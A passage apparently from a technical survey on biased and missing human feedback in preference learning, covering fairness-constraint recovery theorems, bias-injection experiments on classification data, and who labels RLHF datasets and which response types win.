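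Neither measures a shared bias. The people in the second row who always pick the answer that agrees may believe that Sydney is the capital. If so, they will give the same wrong label every time.

### Behavior and preferences in general

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a much broader argument. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes. An AI system has to infer the reward function and the planner from the person's behavior. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

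Even so, every reward function remains possible, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behavior. Consider a rater who always picks agreement. The rater may want nothing and pick it out of habit, may want to pick agreement, or may want to avoid agreement but always do the opposite. The rater would produce the same labels in all three cases. If no reward function can be ruled out, then whatever the AI system does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the largest possible loss.

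When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function yields the behavior in one short step, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior. The three odd explanations consist of that program plus a few lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the wants and the planner also takes only a few lines, so every sensible explanation has a rival of nearly equal length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

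They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as irrational.

One objection to this conjecture is that the sensible explanation, even if long, may be the shortest way to generate the behavior, if wants and imperfect planning actually produce it. The odd explanations would then be no shorter, since they contain a program for the same behavior. The counterargument is that the sensible explanation also implies how large the person's mistake is in each situation, and including this information must make the explanation longer unless it follows easily from the behavior. Neither argument has been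 proved. Either way, the explanation with reversed wants is a problem, because it differs from the sensible one by only a few symbols, with the exact number depending on the programming language.

The rival explanations of a person agree about what that person would do in every situation, including ones nobody has tried, so no experiment on the person's behavior can separate them. In physics, a theorist could move all the complexity of the universe from its laws into its starting conditions, or the reverse, but a wrong division will usually give wrong predictions about what would happen if the starting conditions changed. This difference answers another objection, that the argument would undermine physics too.

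People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many such assumptions an AI system would need. In the optimistic case, a few labeled examples of biases are enough for the system to start understanding psychology papers and other writing about human error. In the pessimistic case, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, so the system generalizes wrongly as soon as it goes beyond the labeled examples. A commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a bias may affect one more than the other. This could expose some biases, but not one that affects both equally.

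### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a system can infer what people value if it learns from data how they plan. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids to reach rewards. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some also acted partly at random. The researchers used a neural network to learn how each kind of person planned and to infer which squares that person valued. They then measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred values.

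| What the method assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| True values known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Person close to optimal, with the details learned | 86.4% |
| Person optimal apart from random noise, nothing learned | 79.7% |
| Person perfectly optimal, nothing learned | 67.0% |
| None of these, with planner and values learned together | 2.6% |

The last method assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks, but this wasn't enough to learn the bias. The system also had to know the true values in some tasks or start from the assumption that people are roughly competent. With either of these, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But when the simulated person was in fact optimal, the neural network recovered only about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact model of planning.

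The second assumption is natural for someone walking toward a goal but less safe for raters. A rater can be competent overall and still favor answers that agree with the user whenever the user holds a false belief. In the Sydney example, assuming that raters are roughly right would mean accepting the 60% at face value.

A known bias can even make behavior more informative. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which one they value more. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer which reward they prefer.

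### When only some prompts are affected

A bias may affect only certain prompts, and the developer may not know which. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how many comparisons it would take to learn the right behavior in that case. A share h of prompts are hard, and on these one response wins with probability 1/2 + d and the other with 1/2 − d. On all other prompts, either response is equally likely to win. Gaikwad imagines two worlds that differ only in which response is better on the hard prompts. A developer who picks the wrong world loses an amount G.

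The paper's main result is that after n prompts, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is no less than

(G/4) × exp(−nhκ), where κ = 2d × log[(1 + 2d) / (1 − 2d)].

For example, if 5% of prompts are hard and the labels on them lean by 10 percentage points, the developer needs at least 794 prompts to bring this bound down to 1% of G.

Gaikwad then supposes that the developer has a tool that flags the hard prompts. The developer labels only those and takes a majority vote. According to the paper, this reduces the loss to 1% of G after about 4,600 prompts, of which 230 are hard and need a label. The developer can skip labeling the other 95%, but the number of prompts still depends on h in the same way, and the proof of the lower bound also applies to a developer with the tool.

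The two results depend on the labels being different in the two worlds. But as the paper defines them, they are the same:

| | Better response on hard prompts | Chance that the label favors the better response | Chance that the label favors response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Response 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Second world | Response 2 | 40% | 60% |

The two worlds differ in which response is better and in the direction of the lean, and these differences cancel. This is the same problem as the shared tilt, but on only a subset of prompts. The lower bound still holds, but it is much too optimistic, because no number of labels can distinguish the two worlds. The majority vote on flagged prompts also fails, because it favors response 1 in both worlds and response 1 is better in only one.

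The calculations work if most labels favor the better response in both worlds. But then the labels are noisy rather than biased, and the usual remedy is to collect more of them.

Knowing which prompts are affected still lets a developer discard the labels on those prompts or pay for more careful ones. But reversing the labels requires knowing that they tend to favor the worse response, which the flag doesn't show.

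### Intervening instead of watching

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI system can tell a biased user from an unbiased one by watching their choices. The user repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from experience which ones tend to succeed. The system sees the choices but not the outcomes.

Suppose two options succeed 80% and 50% of the time, but the user notices only half of the successes. To this user, the options appear to succeed 40% and 25% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed 40% and 25% of the time, and who starts with the same beliefs and learns in the same way, will make choices with exactly the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds however many choices the system records. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than guessing at telling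 the two users apart. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could distinguish them.

If the system can make an option fail, it can detect confirmation bias, in which users who expect an option to succeed discount its failures. After a series of forced failures, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. When the system intervened only if users chose the option themselves, the test took 27 rounds but caused unbiased users fewer failures, 9.6 on average.

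The test does not work on the user who overlooks half of the successes, because that user recognizes every failure and so sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user would. A developer therefore has to suspect a particular kind of bias before choosing an intervention that can reveal it. Biechy and colleagues also warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

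With annotators, a developer can intervene more gently by changing something that ought to affect the tilt but not the value of the responses. For example, to test the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favor agreement more when they label responses to their own prompts, a developer could give the same pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to other people. If the prompt writers chose agreement 60% of the time and the others 45%, the writers' tilt toward agreement would be 0.61 greater in log-odds. This would be good evidence of bias, since the correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who asks it. But it would measure only the difference between the groups, and the others might be biased too.

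### What a fairness constraint assumes

A fairness constraint avoids this limit by assuming that the groups are equal in some specified way. The recovery theorem assumes that p and η are the same in both groups. In the Swahili example, this means assuming that rater bias, rather than the quality of the answers, explains why refusals are preferred on harmless prompts.

Since the constraint only compares groups, it can't detect a bias that they share. If the English raters had the same bias as the Swahili raters, the labels would favor refusals on harmless prompts in both languages. A reward model that always preferred refusals would satisfy equal opportunity, with a rate of 0% in each language, and would make the fewest errors on the records, so constrained training would select it. Similarly, a constraint across languages won't remove sycophancy if people everywhere like to hear that they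 are right.

The developer therefore needs two kinds of evidence: that one group's labels are reliable, and that the groups are equal in the way the constraint requires. The biased labels can't provide either, but a small audit might. In the example, careful annotators would prefer the answer in 56% of pairs in both languages, and two of them judging the same pair would disagree 32% of the time. If every pair is equally contentious, that disagreement rate implies an η of 0.2, by the formula in the previous section. The share of best choices that favor the answer is then

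p = (0.56 − η) / (1 − 2η) = 0.6.

A developer could measure both rates in each language and compare the results. About 380 pairs per language would estimate the 56% to within 5 percentage points, but p only to within about 8, even if η is known exactly. The pairs should be a random sample of everything the developer sent to the raters, including pairs they skipped, because the remaining records are already distorted. The careful annotators must also be free of the bias. For factual questions, the developer can check this against reference works. For refusals, the developer may need to rely on bilingual experts who have time to think and know the policy the raters were supposed to apply.

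Evidence can also come from outside the labeling process. Blum and Stangl's example assumes that two groups commit certain crimes equally often, which would need support from something other than arrest records, such as anonymous surveys. A developer could check whether Swahili speakers rephrase harmless questions after a refusal as often as English speakers do. This is weaker evidence than an audit, since the two groups may differ in how readily they try again.

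If an audit finds that the groups differ, the developer can still use a constraint. Suppose the audit suggests that the best reward model's rates should be 86% in English and 80% in Swahili. The developer could require that difference instead of equality, although Blum and Stangl's theorem doesn't guarantee recovery in that case.

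## Experiments that inject a known bias into classification data

Biased data rarely come with correct labels, so a developer usually can't check whether a correction has recovered the right classifier. Researchers can instead take a dataset that they treat as correct, add a known bias to the training portion, and score classifiers on the unaltered test portion. Such experiments show how well the recovery theorem applies with limited data, ordinary software and biases that only roughly match its assumptions.

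### The theorem with limited data

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, built software for these experiments and tried it on Blum and Stangl's result for missing records. They generated artificial people with three numerical features, and group B made up a fifth of the data (r = 0.2). They labelled each group with its own linear rule, which accepted half of the group (p = 0.5), and then flipped 40% of the outcomes at random (η = 0.4). The injected bias removed up to 95% of group B's positive records.

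The theorem's inequalities hold at every bias level. (The paper's version of the inequality about rejecting everyone omits group B's negatives, so it could never fail. When they are included, the left-hand side is still at least 0.08.) Akpinar and colleagues trained a logistic regression under equalized odds and measured how often its predictions matched those of a model fitted to unbiased data. The table averages the results over all bias levels and 50 runs, and adds the expected number of positives in group B.

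| Training examples before deletion | Matching predictions | Group B's positives before deletion | Group B's positives after a 90% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | 30 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | 300 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | 3,000 | 300 |

With 300 examples and 90% of the positives gone, the software had to estimate group B's true positive rate from about three people, and only 64% of the predictions for group B matched. Even a model trained on unbiased data fell far short of the best possible accuracy with 300 or 3,000 examples, so bias was not the only difficulty.

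With 3,000 examples, ordinary training matched the unbiased model better than constrained training did when no more than 20% of the positives were missing. With 30,000, constrained training did better at almost every bias level. In theory, ordinary training needs no correction here until a third of the positives are missing, because below that level positives still outnumber negatives among the people it should accept. But logistic regression fits a smooth curve to a step function, so its cutoff moves even when fewer positives are missing.

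The comparison probably also favors ordinary training when the bias is mild, because the ordinary model then learns from nearly the same records as the unbiased model. The constrained model was more accurate on the test labels at all three sample sizes. The differences are necessarily small, because guessing scores 50% and the best rule only 60%.

Akpinar and colleagues then violated the assumptions while still using 30,000 training examples. When the best classifier accepted 80% of group A and 50% of group B, only 42% of the constrained model's predictions for group B matched the benchmark. The best classifier's true positive rates in this case are 86% for group A and 60% for group B, so equalized odds excludes it.

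They also varied the share of flipped outcomes in group B from 0 to 45% while keeping it at 40% in group A. The further apart the two shares were, the worse the constrained model did in group B. If 20% of group B's outcomes are flipped, the best rule accepts 80% of the labeled positives in group B but only 60% of those in group A. This confirms that uneven noise can make equalized odds fail. It doesn't test Blum and Stangl's claim about wrong labels, which concerns equal opportunity and flips in one direction.

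Deleting 99% of group B's training examples at random, regardless of label, reduced the match in that group to 69%. The theorem's inequalities still hold, but only about 60 of the group's 6,000 examples remain.

### Wrong labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, injected label bias into simulated data and into COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. One of their methods penalized any difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, which pushes a classifier toward demographic parity. They scored the classifiers by F1, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms.

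The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than an ordinary one on the biased labels, but they scored better on the unbiased labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. Wick and colleagues plot these differences without stating their size. The result fits Sharma and Deshpande's conclusion that demographic parity can correct wrong labels, which Blum and Stangl had denied. But it holds only if the groups are alike. Wick and colleagues had removed examples from the COMPAS test data until both groups had the same rate of positives. Without that step, fairness lowered the score when the label bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large.

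Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that a constraint can also do harm. They used Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random, in both directions, and left the men's labels correct.

| Result on clean labels | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
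| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| True positive rate, women | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |

The men lost more than twice as much accuracy as the women, although the men's labels were unchanged. Wang and colleagues explain the loss with a theorem. They argue that if two groups are identical except for random label flips in one, a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels can't distinguish positives from negatives at all. But this is true only of classifiers that treat the groups alike. A classifier that uses group membership can meet the constraint by accepting somewhat more people in one group.

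The theorem doesn't fit the numbers well either. The numbers imply that 89% of the women are positives (the positive label is the lower income), so even after the flips only about 5% of the women's positive labels are wrong. On the recorded labels, the unconstrained classifier therefore accepted about 95% of the women's positives and 92% of the men's. Accepting a few more men would have closed the gap. The constrained classifier's rates, about 96% and 98%, are no closer together, so much of the damage probably came from the optimization.

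The effect was milder in another of their experiments on Adult. Overall accuracy under equalized odds was 83.8% with clean labels, 83.2% when 10% of the women's labels were wrong and 81.4% when 30% were wrong. The experiment had no unconstrained classifier for comparison.

Wang and colleagues also tried correcting the loss and the constraint for the noise. With more labels flipped in both groups, training under equalized odds reached 76.1% accuracy on Adult. One correction raised this to 81.2% when the researchers supplied the true noise rates, but reached only 76.0% when the rates were estimated from the data. Both versions reduced the gap between the groups from 8.4 percentage points to about 1.4.

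The formula behind the corrected constraint is wrong because it treats the true acceptance rates as averages of the recorded ones, when the recorded rates are averages of the true ones. If 20% of labels are flipped at random in data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a perfect classifier accepts 80% of the labeled positives and 20% of the labeled negatives. The formula then gives a true positive rate of 68%, when the actual rate is 100%.

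In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) added bias to student data by subtracting points from the grades of boys or men before applying the pass mark. They tested eight corrections that change either the data before training or the predictions afterwards.

One correction adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds. It scored well on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the clean ones. The two best corrections brought the classifier closer to demographic parity or equal opportunity by reversing uncertain decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group and against the other group. Both scored poorly on the biased labels, so a developer who had only those labels would have chosen the wrong method.

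This ranking agrees with the theory for wrong labels, in which equal opportunity and demographic parity can succeed and equalized odds fails. The evidence is indirect, though, because Legast and colleagues left out constrained training. They worried that it can make a model select the weakest members of a minority group when stronger ones are available.

### Missing records

Wick and colleagues also made positives from the protected group less likely to enter the training data, with label bias fixed at 20%. Ordinary training then disadvantaged that group, while the parity penalty and reweighting both overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. Both methods used statistics from the distorted training data. When Wick and colleagues instead calculated the penalty on unlabeled data without selection bias, the classifier stayed close to parity and was more accurate.

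The theory predicts this difference, because the unlabeled data stood in for the original population, where demographic parity can still work.

Favier and colleagues interpret the charts differently, seeing reweighting as correcting selection bias but not label bias. The selection experiment always included some label bias, so it can't fully settle the question. Legast and colleagues tested selection bias separately by deleting the records of men who passed and women who failed. On data from an online science course, reweighting improved accuracy and fairness. Two methods that aimed for demographic parity on the remaining records disadvantaged women, whom the bias had favored.

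Missing records often did little harm. In the two larger student datasets, each with over 7,000 people, deleting men at random barely affected ordinary training. Neither did deleting mostly low-scoring men, as long as the features predicted results well. After Legast and colleagues removed the most useful features, deleting low-scoring men made the classifiers worse. Even then, removing every man from the training data produced classifiers overall at least as good as those trained on the undamaged data.

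That is possible because similar rules predict success for men and women in these courses. A developer can then learn the rule from one group and apply it to both, the case Blum and Stangl set aside as uninteresting. These datasets are therefore an easy test for a correction. Akpinar and colleagues' artificial data are a harder test because each group has a different rule.

### The choice of algorithm

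The theorem is about the best classifier that satisfies a constraint, but software may not find that classifier. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, ran the broadest test using Blum and Stangl's kinds of bias. They tried 100 combinations of β₊ and β₋, with both values between 0.1 and 1, and ten values of ν from 0 to 0.9. They repeated every setting five times on Adult, COMPAS, two banking datasets and one synthetic dataset.

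Many of the fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Three remained stable: reweighting, an adaptive version of it, and the algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that averages many classifiers, here with equalized odds. Grid search, a simpler version of that algorithm, was very unstable. It tries a range of penalties and keeps a single classifier. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help when the data are biased. The difference may also arise because the original algorithm's guarantee covers the average of the classifiers and not any one of them.

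Akpinar and colleagues also used grid search, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason for their disappointing results with small samples. They got very similar results with a different method, which trains an ordinary classifier and then adjusts each group's threshold.

Stability is also a weaker result than recovery, because a classifier can be equally mediocre at every level of bias. Logistic regression with no correction was relatively stable in these tests and often fairer than many of the methods designed for fairness.

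Sharma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why reweighting is stable when either positives or negatives are missing. With enough data, the expected loss is at most 16/α³ times that of the best classifier, where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. This bound is very loose. Even if all four combinations are equally common, it allows 16 times the best classifier's error, so it guarantees nothing once that error exceeds 6.25%. For the first bank in the earlier sections, α is one third and the factor is 432.

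### Two sets of labels for the same people

In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), Lenders and Calders object that simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. Their alternative is a dataset with two labels for each student. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), they describe one label as the result the student deserves and the other as the decision of people who were biased against men.

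*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used this dataset to compare methods for enforcing fairness criteria such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. The dataset covers 856 students. The biased labels are people's guesses about how each student did at school, and the other labels are the actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained classifiers on the guesses and enforced fairness with varying strength. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best balance of fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

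This is better evidence than another simulation because no formula generated the errors. But it is only one small dataset, and the researchers knew which group the guesses disadvantaged. Defrance and colleagues also think some bias probably remains in the school results.

### What the experimenter decides

In most of these studies, the researchers chose both the truth and how to distort it. The form of the distortion can determine whether a constraint works. Blum and Stangl's label bias affects strong and weak candidates at the same rate, which is why the best classifier still satisfies equal opportunity. A penalty on grades, by contrast, affects only students near the pass mark.

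Suppose 30% of the students who pass do so by less than two points, and the best classifier accepts 60% of these narrow passes and 95% of the clear ones. In the group with correct labels, it accepts 84.5% of all passes. In the other group, taking two points off every score turns the narrow passes into fails, so the classifier accepts 95% of the remaining labeled passes. The best classifier therefore violates equal opportunity on these labels, while one that is too strict with the disadvantaged group could satisfy it.

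The supposedly clean data may also be biased. COMPAS counts a person as reoffending only if the authorities record a new offense within two years, as Wick and colleagues note, so differences in policing can affect its labels. When Sharma and colleagues score classifiers on the original COMPAS labels, they measure how well a method undoes the bias they added, but they treat any bias already in those labels as correct.

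A successful experiment therefore shows that a method can correct one kind of bias in one kind of data. A failure can be more informative, because if a constraint doesn't recover the right classifier when the bias fits the theorem exactly, as happened with 300 training examples, there is little reason to trust it with a similar amount of real data.

Akpinar and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could run such tests before relying on a method. A bank that suspected its loan officers of marking down applicants from one neighborhood could mark down more of them at random and see how much the classifier changed. The test would show how sensitive the method is to that bias, but the bank would need evidence from outside its records to learn how much of the bias they already contained. In hiring, researchers can get such evidence from audit studies, in which they send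 employers matched applications from fictitious people in different groups. *The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, uses audit studies to check fairness corrections for hiring algorithms.

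## What preference datasets show about missing and mislabeled feedback

In the experiments on classification data, researchers added the bias themselves, so they knew its form and size. Public preference datasets show which biases arise unplanned. They can show who gave the labels, which responses those people saw, and which kinds of response tended to win. But they rarely record which response should have won, so it is hard to tell a bias from a preference.

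### Who gives the labels

A few similar people supplied much of the early RLHF feedback. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the annotators in several early projects. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 28 workers gave more than 80% of the feedback. All of them lived in the United States, and none was older than 54.

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to widen the pool of people giving feedback. Participants talked to 21 language models about topics of their choice and rated the responses, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes Community Alignment, a newer and larger dataset from Meta that is mostly not in English.

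| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries of residence | 38 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 people (UK, US) | 2,215 people (all five countries) |

PRISM's participants are still far from representative of the world's population. Nearly half live in the United States or the United Kingdom, 65% are white and 59% have a university degree. Nine were born in India and four in China. The dataset includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus. Much of this skew comes from the recruitment platform. Kirk and colleagues wanted fluent English speakers who lived in their country of birth, and all 6,584 workers on the platform in Africa who met these criteria were in South Africa.

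Even the British and American samples, which were supposed to match the census, did not quite match it. Kirk and colleagues resampled them by age, gender and ethnicity, which brought every group to within about 7 percentage points of its census share. The British sample still had too few people over 65, and the American one still had too many white people. Resampling can't add people who never took part, and it shrank the American sample from 297 eligible people to 230.

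For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues gave a recruitment company target shares that mirrored the users of generative AI in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The final pool deviated significantly from those targets, so they also built the balanced subset. The company screened for some proficiency in English, and the instructions were in English, so the dataset leaves out people in all five countries who speak no English. It does cover some places that PRISM barely reaches. PRISM has no participants living in India, while *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, counts 53,988 rows from India in Community Alignment, using only prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

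Kirk and colleagues simulated 100 randomly drawn people choosing one language model for everybody, based on their average ratings. When only men chose, the American sample as a whole tended to get a model it liked less. When only white people chose, the sample as a whole did slightly better than with a representative 100 but the non-white participants did worse, so an average can hide a loss to the group that is missing.

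Under the theorem, a group can give few labels without being biased. If its labels go missing at the same rate whichever response they favor, β₊ equals β₋, and the remaining labels still represent the group correctly. A developer can then give those labels more weight, but this only works if enough of them remain, and five people are too few to represent more than a billion Hindus.

### Responses that annotators never see

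Annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries, using 60 everyday prompts such as requests for travel tips. Each prompt came with a default response from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 and three others that the researchers had selected to express different values. Some sets contrasted traditional values, such as religion and family, with secular ones, while others contrasted an emphasis on security, which political scientists call survival values, with one on self-expression.

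People in every country differed widely in which values they preferred, but the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive responses in English. When the researchers drew four responses from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

To test how this affects training, they used an AI judge that always tried to pick the more traditional response, so no annotator's bias could interfere. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the judge's choices with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model without a separate reward model. When the judge chose among responses from a single model, the trained version was no more traditional than the original, winning 49% of comparisons. The trained version won 56% when the judge chose among PRISM's original responses, which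 came from 21 models, and 81% when one model wrote all four responses together with an instruction to represent diverse values.

In principle, the theorem can still hold with this kind of gap. A pair without a traditional response is missing no matter which response would have won, so β₊ and β₋ are again equal, as long as models don't omit traditional responses mainly where people would have liked them. In practice, almost no informative pairs remain. Changing the instruction can help with that, though a constraint can't, and Community Alignment uses the new instruction for most of its responses.

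### Where annotators disagree

The theorem also assumes that the groups would agree if nobody made mistakes, or at least that the best classifier would accept the same share of each group. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) measured how far judgments differ between demographic groups. They showed 1,000 annotators pairs of online comments, many of them toxic. The two comments in each pair were similar but mentioned different groups of people, and the annotators said whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other.

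The table gives the odds that members of a group found unequal treatment acceptable, relative to a reference group. To make the ratios easier to read, the last column uses an assumed acceptance rate of 30% in the reference group.

| Group | Reference group | Odds ratio | Share, if the reference is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | Bachelor's degree | 0.56 | 19% |
| High school diploma | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 25% |
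| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 26% |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 27% |
| White | Non-white | 0.94 (not significant) | 29% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) | 29% |
| Men | Women | 1.01 (not significant) | 30% |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 32% |

(This result follows from the paper's table and definitions, although its text says the opposite about age.) Most of the gaps are a few percentage points, and they are probably smaller on ordinary material, because Lerner and colleagues chose the pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about most. They also trained a classifier on each group's labels, and it usually predicted that group's labels no better than the other groups' classifiers did.

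Even a modest gap between groups of annotators can make the best reward model violate a fairness constraint. In the example of English and Swahili prompts, careful annotators in both languages preferred the answer over the refusal in 56% of pairs. Suppose the odds of preferring the answer in Swahili were instead 0.79 times those in English, the gap Lerner and colleagues found between people with high school diplomas and people with degrees. Careful Swahili annotators would then prefer the answer in 50% of pairs, and p would be 0.5 instead of 0.6. The best reward model's rates would be 86% in English and 80% in Swahili, which would violate equal opportunity.

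Groups of annotators can be hard to compare because they may judge different things. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effects of identity on topic and found that 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Still, 84% of the clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them, so a participant's demographic group only partly predicts what they asked about.

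In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans, chosen to balance age and ethnicity, judge the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. Each rater marked every conversation as safe or unsafe on several criteria. Some ethnic groups agreed among themselves significantly more than others, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, and white raters had the largest share who chose the most popular label. The groups had only 13 to 25 people each after quality checks. High agreement also doesn't show that a group is right, since its members may share a bias. Aroyo and colleagues call the differences diversity and say it is debatable whether they should be seen as bias.

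In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the five countries looked much alike on the two value dimensions, which the researchers suggest may be because the prompts concerned everyday, non-political matters. But the share of choices that went to Llama's default response was 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The lower share in India could have several causes. Indian participants may have liked the style less. Llama may also write worse Hindi than English, in which case they were right to choose its response less often. Or more of them may have clicked carelessly, which would pull the share toward the 25% expected by chance. Forcing the shares to match would be appropriate only if careless clicking caused the difference.

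### Which response types win

In most preference pairs, the two responses differ in several ways, so a win for the longer response doesn't prove that people preferred it for its length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels any effect of the rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset scored the pairs.

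A reward model's skew is the share of pairs in which it favors the version with the exaggerated feature. Its miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with most of the human judges. Skew was 89.5% for lists and 60.1% for length. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the features. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% for lists, because the human judges liked lists too.

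Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify such patterns, and the models do appear to have turned a small preference for jargon in the data into a large one.

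Part of the apparent amplification comes from the measurement. A reward model that learned the 54.4% preference exactly would score jargon 0.18 higher. Skew ignores the size of that lead, so in pairs that differed only in jargon, the model would have a skew of 100%. If the human judges had the same 54.4% preference, majorities of three would choose the jargon in about 57% of pairs. The model would appear miscalibrated in the other 43%, even though it fitted its data perfectly.

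That doesn't explain everything, because the judges in the experiment liked jargon less than the training data suggest. On the isolated pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. A plausible reason is that jargon in ordinary responses accompanies something people do value, such as detail. If so, the original labels may be correct, and the reward model has learned to reward the wrong feature. This resembles the planted keyword in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where no label was wrong. Correcting labels would not remove this problem, which differs from the labeling bias that Blum and Stangl describe.

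Raters in the Swahili example wrongly favor refusals, but PRISM's participants tended to mark them down. In a regression on all the ratings, Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered a response's score, as did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though by less. Numbered points, extra length and a closing question raised it. (The researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words, so this is weak evidence about long responses.) Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The participants may not have been biased, since marking down a refusal is an error only when the request deserved an answer. If they were, a developer who assumed that annotators always overrate refusals would have chosen the wrong response type to protect.

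### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is easier to assess, because a user's claim is sometimes plainly right or wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared HH-RLHF and Community Alignment with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses. For prompts that contained a claim, an AI grader rated how valid the claim was and how strongly each response agreed with it.

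| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

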